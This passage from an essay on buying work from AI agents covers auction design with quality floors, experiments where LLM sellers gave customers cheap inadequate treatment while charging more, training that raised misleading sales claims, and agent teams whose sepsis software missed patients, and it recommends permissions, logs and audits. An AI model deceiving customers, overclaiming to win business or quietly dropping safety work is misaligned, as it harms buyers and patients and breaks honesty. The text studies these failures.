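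This suits a market where the cheapest sellers charge less because they cut corners, while cost differences among the others have little to do with quality. Suppose the job is worth $100 and the buyer bears any harm. An agent that costs $20 to run does $40 of harm on average. Each extra dollar spent on running it removes $5 of that harm, until none is left at $28, and any spending above that is wasted.

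The method for finding the best floor comes from Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, which generalises the lowball lottery. For each running cost c, calculate

value after harm − c − (c − 20).

The last term reflects the profit the buyer has to leave to sellers when it can't see their costs. It takes this form because all costs between $20 and $40 are equally likely. The floor belongs at the cost where the result equals its average over all cheaper agents, about $32.65 here.

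| Award rule | Average price, two bidders | Average harm, two bidders | Buyer's gain, two bidders | Buyer's gain, ten bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | $33.33 | $13.87 | $52.80 | $45.42 |
| Floor of $32.65 with lottery | $35.02 | $10.94 | $54.04 | $54.70 |
| Random draw at $40 | $40.00 | $8.00 | $52.00 | $52.00 |

The floor gains the buyer little more than a dollar with two bidders and more than nine dollars with ten, because an ordinary auction with that many bidders nearly always selects an agent that does almost no safety work. A platform that also counted the operators' profits would set the floor higher, at about $38.

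The evidence from real contracts is modest. Lopomo and colleagues used data from past auctions, rather than a trial, to estimate what would have happened if Italian governments had used the researchers' auction instead of taking the lowest bid. According to Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality* (2024), the governments would have paid a bit more at first but saved a few percentage points once delays and overruns were counted.

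A floor helps only if it excludes the right bids. It doesn't help in one of Zhang's examples, where reliability rises with a machine's cost, and rises fastest among the most expensive machines. The buyer there does best by banning bids in the upper part of the range, except those at the very top. This raises its gain by about 8% over an ordinary auction.

Agent markets raise two larger problems. The theory assumes each seller's quality is fixed before the auction, but an operator that can skip checks after winning will do so as readily at $33 as at $25. The floor can help the shop avoid operators whose whole setup is careless, but it doesn't stop the winner from skipping checks. A lottery also rewards entering many times, as the Italian average-bid auctions did, so one operator could list 20 agents and win most of the draws. A platform shouldn't try a lottery until it can tell which agents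 belong to the same operator.

### Sellers that skip work in simulated markets

Safety work could decline in these markets if buyers choose careless agents over careful ones, if agents are trained to win customers, or if work is split among agents so that nobody looks after the whole. Experiments have tested parts of this, but none has tested all three together.

The simulated expert markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* come closest to testing how sellers behave. Four sellers and four customers, all running GPT-5.1, traded in each market. Each customer had either a small problem or a big one, and only the seller knew which. The cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while the thorough one cost $6 and fixed both.

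Sellers given no goal, or told to maximise their own payoff, planned to give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down but didn't stop the fraud. Customers entered the market once prices were low enough, without considering what sellers had an incentive to do at those prices.

Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised the market's total income from $234 to $322 when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered income from about $15 a round to less than $10 when sellers were self-interested. Requiring sellers to fix the customer's problem ruled out inadequate treatment by design, although sellers still overcharged. Telling sellers to care about fairness or total income nearly eliminated inadequate treatment.

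All the sellers in a market had the same instructions, so customers never had an honest seller to switch to. The experiment shows that price competition didn't make dishonest sellers behave better, but it doesn't show that the market favored them over honest ones. Customers also learned their payoff after every round, so they could see when a treatment had failed. Skipped security checks would be even harder to punish, because buyers might not see the effects.

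### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win customers. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, and simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches. One training method used only the winning pitches, and the other also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

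| Model and training | Wins against untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen, with comments | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama, with comments | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful, so an operator that trains its agent on winning bids could end up with false claims it never asked for.

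The effect on sales pitches was small, however. Misleading pitches became more common in all four runs, but they stayed below 3%. They increased most for Qwen, whose sales barely rose. The paper's headline comparison, a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, combines the sales from one Llama run with the deception from the other. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%.

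People also preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales wasn't just a quirk of the simulated customers. But the study measured what models claim, not whether they skip work after getting the job, so it is better evidence about overclaiming than about safety work that buyers can't see.

### Teams where nobody checks the whole

Safety work can disappear even without competition. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams running the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

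Each team had eight programmers and a manager that split the work into eight parts. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two other models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's name or from tests of one agent.

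Programmers in teams mostly stayed within their own part. They were less likely to run the finished software on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem if they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. When they adjusted for these three behaviors, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank by 84%, from 24 points to 4. The behaviors explained less on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models.

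The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the system's safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. On the news task, even that closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a shared chat helped only some teams.

The agents in this study were cooperating and earned nothing by cutting corners, so the results don't show which sellers a market chooses. They still matter because an agent that wins a job may hire others for parts of it. The shop could get a well-built database from one agent and a well-built website from another without anyone checking whether the website shows customers each other's orders, and paying every agent more wouldn't fix that.

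### Whether buyers, platforms and developers will insist on care

Safety work may be less fragile than the argument so far suggests, because operators aren't the only ones who lose from accidents. The shop could lose customers after a leak, a platform could lose buyers after a few bad stories, and a model developer's name may appear in all of those stories. These firms often have far more money at stake than an operator, and they can refuse to deal with careless agents.

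A minimum standard also protects careful operators from being undercut. If the platform requires everyone to run the $4 of checks and enforces the rule, every honest bid rises by about $4. Developers can help by training models to be careful by default. In the sepsis study, the single Claude agents gave more weight to safety than the teams did, without being paid to do so.

Shavell's analysis supports giving these firms more responsibility. Making a wealthier party liable reduces risk to the extent that it has assets to lose and can control what the operator does. A platform may be a good candidate for this liability because it can remove agents, require records and hold back payments. Direct safety rules also help, because an operator has to follow them before it can work, even if it has few assets. But how well a rule works depends on whether the regulator knows what to require, and the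 rule doesn't make operators pay for the harm that remains.

Self-interest should work best against large, sudden accidents that people can trace to an agent, and much less well against small leaks that surface months later. If 200 customers get more fraudulent calls because an agent copied their phone numbers, they probably won't know which shop was responsible, let alone which platform. By then, the platform has already earned its commission. It may also hesitate to impose a standard that drives operators to a cheaper competitor, so governments have a reason to set some minimum rules.

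### Which defences to put first

Limited permissions should come first, because they work even if the agent is careless, mistaken or owned by someone with no money. The shop can make its own backup, replace the addresses on the working copy with invented ones, block connections to outside services and issue a password that expires on Friday. If this reduces the harm a leak would cause from $20,000 to $1,000, the $4 of checks prevents only $1 of harm on average, so the shop may not need to buy them. Some jobs can't be done this way. For example, an agent hired to correct addresses has to see the real ones.

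The database and the shop's own accounts should also log what the agent opened, changed and sent elsewhere, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit these logs. The shop should keep them for at least as long as a problem might take to appear, perhaps a year, and limit who can read them, since they can contain customer data too. The logs make audits possible, and under a negligence rule they let a careful operator prove that it did the work.

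Random audits give the operator a reason to do what the permissions can't force it to. The shop buys too few jobs to run them, so the platform should. It could reasonably start by auditing 5% of finished jobs with a penalty somewhat above $80, and audit more often where the operator can't pay that much. The items checked should vary and, like Acea's long inspection list, cover the whole job.

The contract should make one operator responsible for the whole job, including the work of every agent it hires, and name one agent to test the finished system against written safety requirements. The testing agent needs the authority to stop the work or send it back, and enough time and money to do so. It should also have a person to contact, because the only safe choice may be to miss the deadline.
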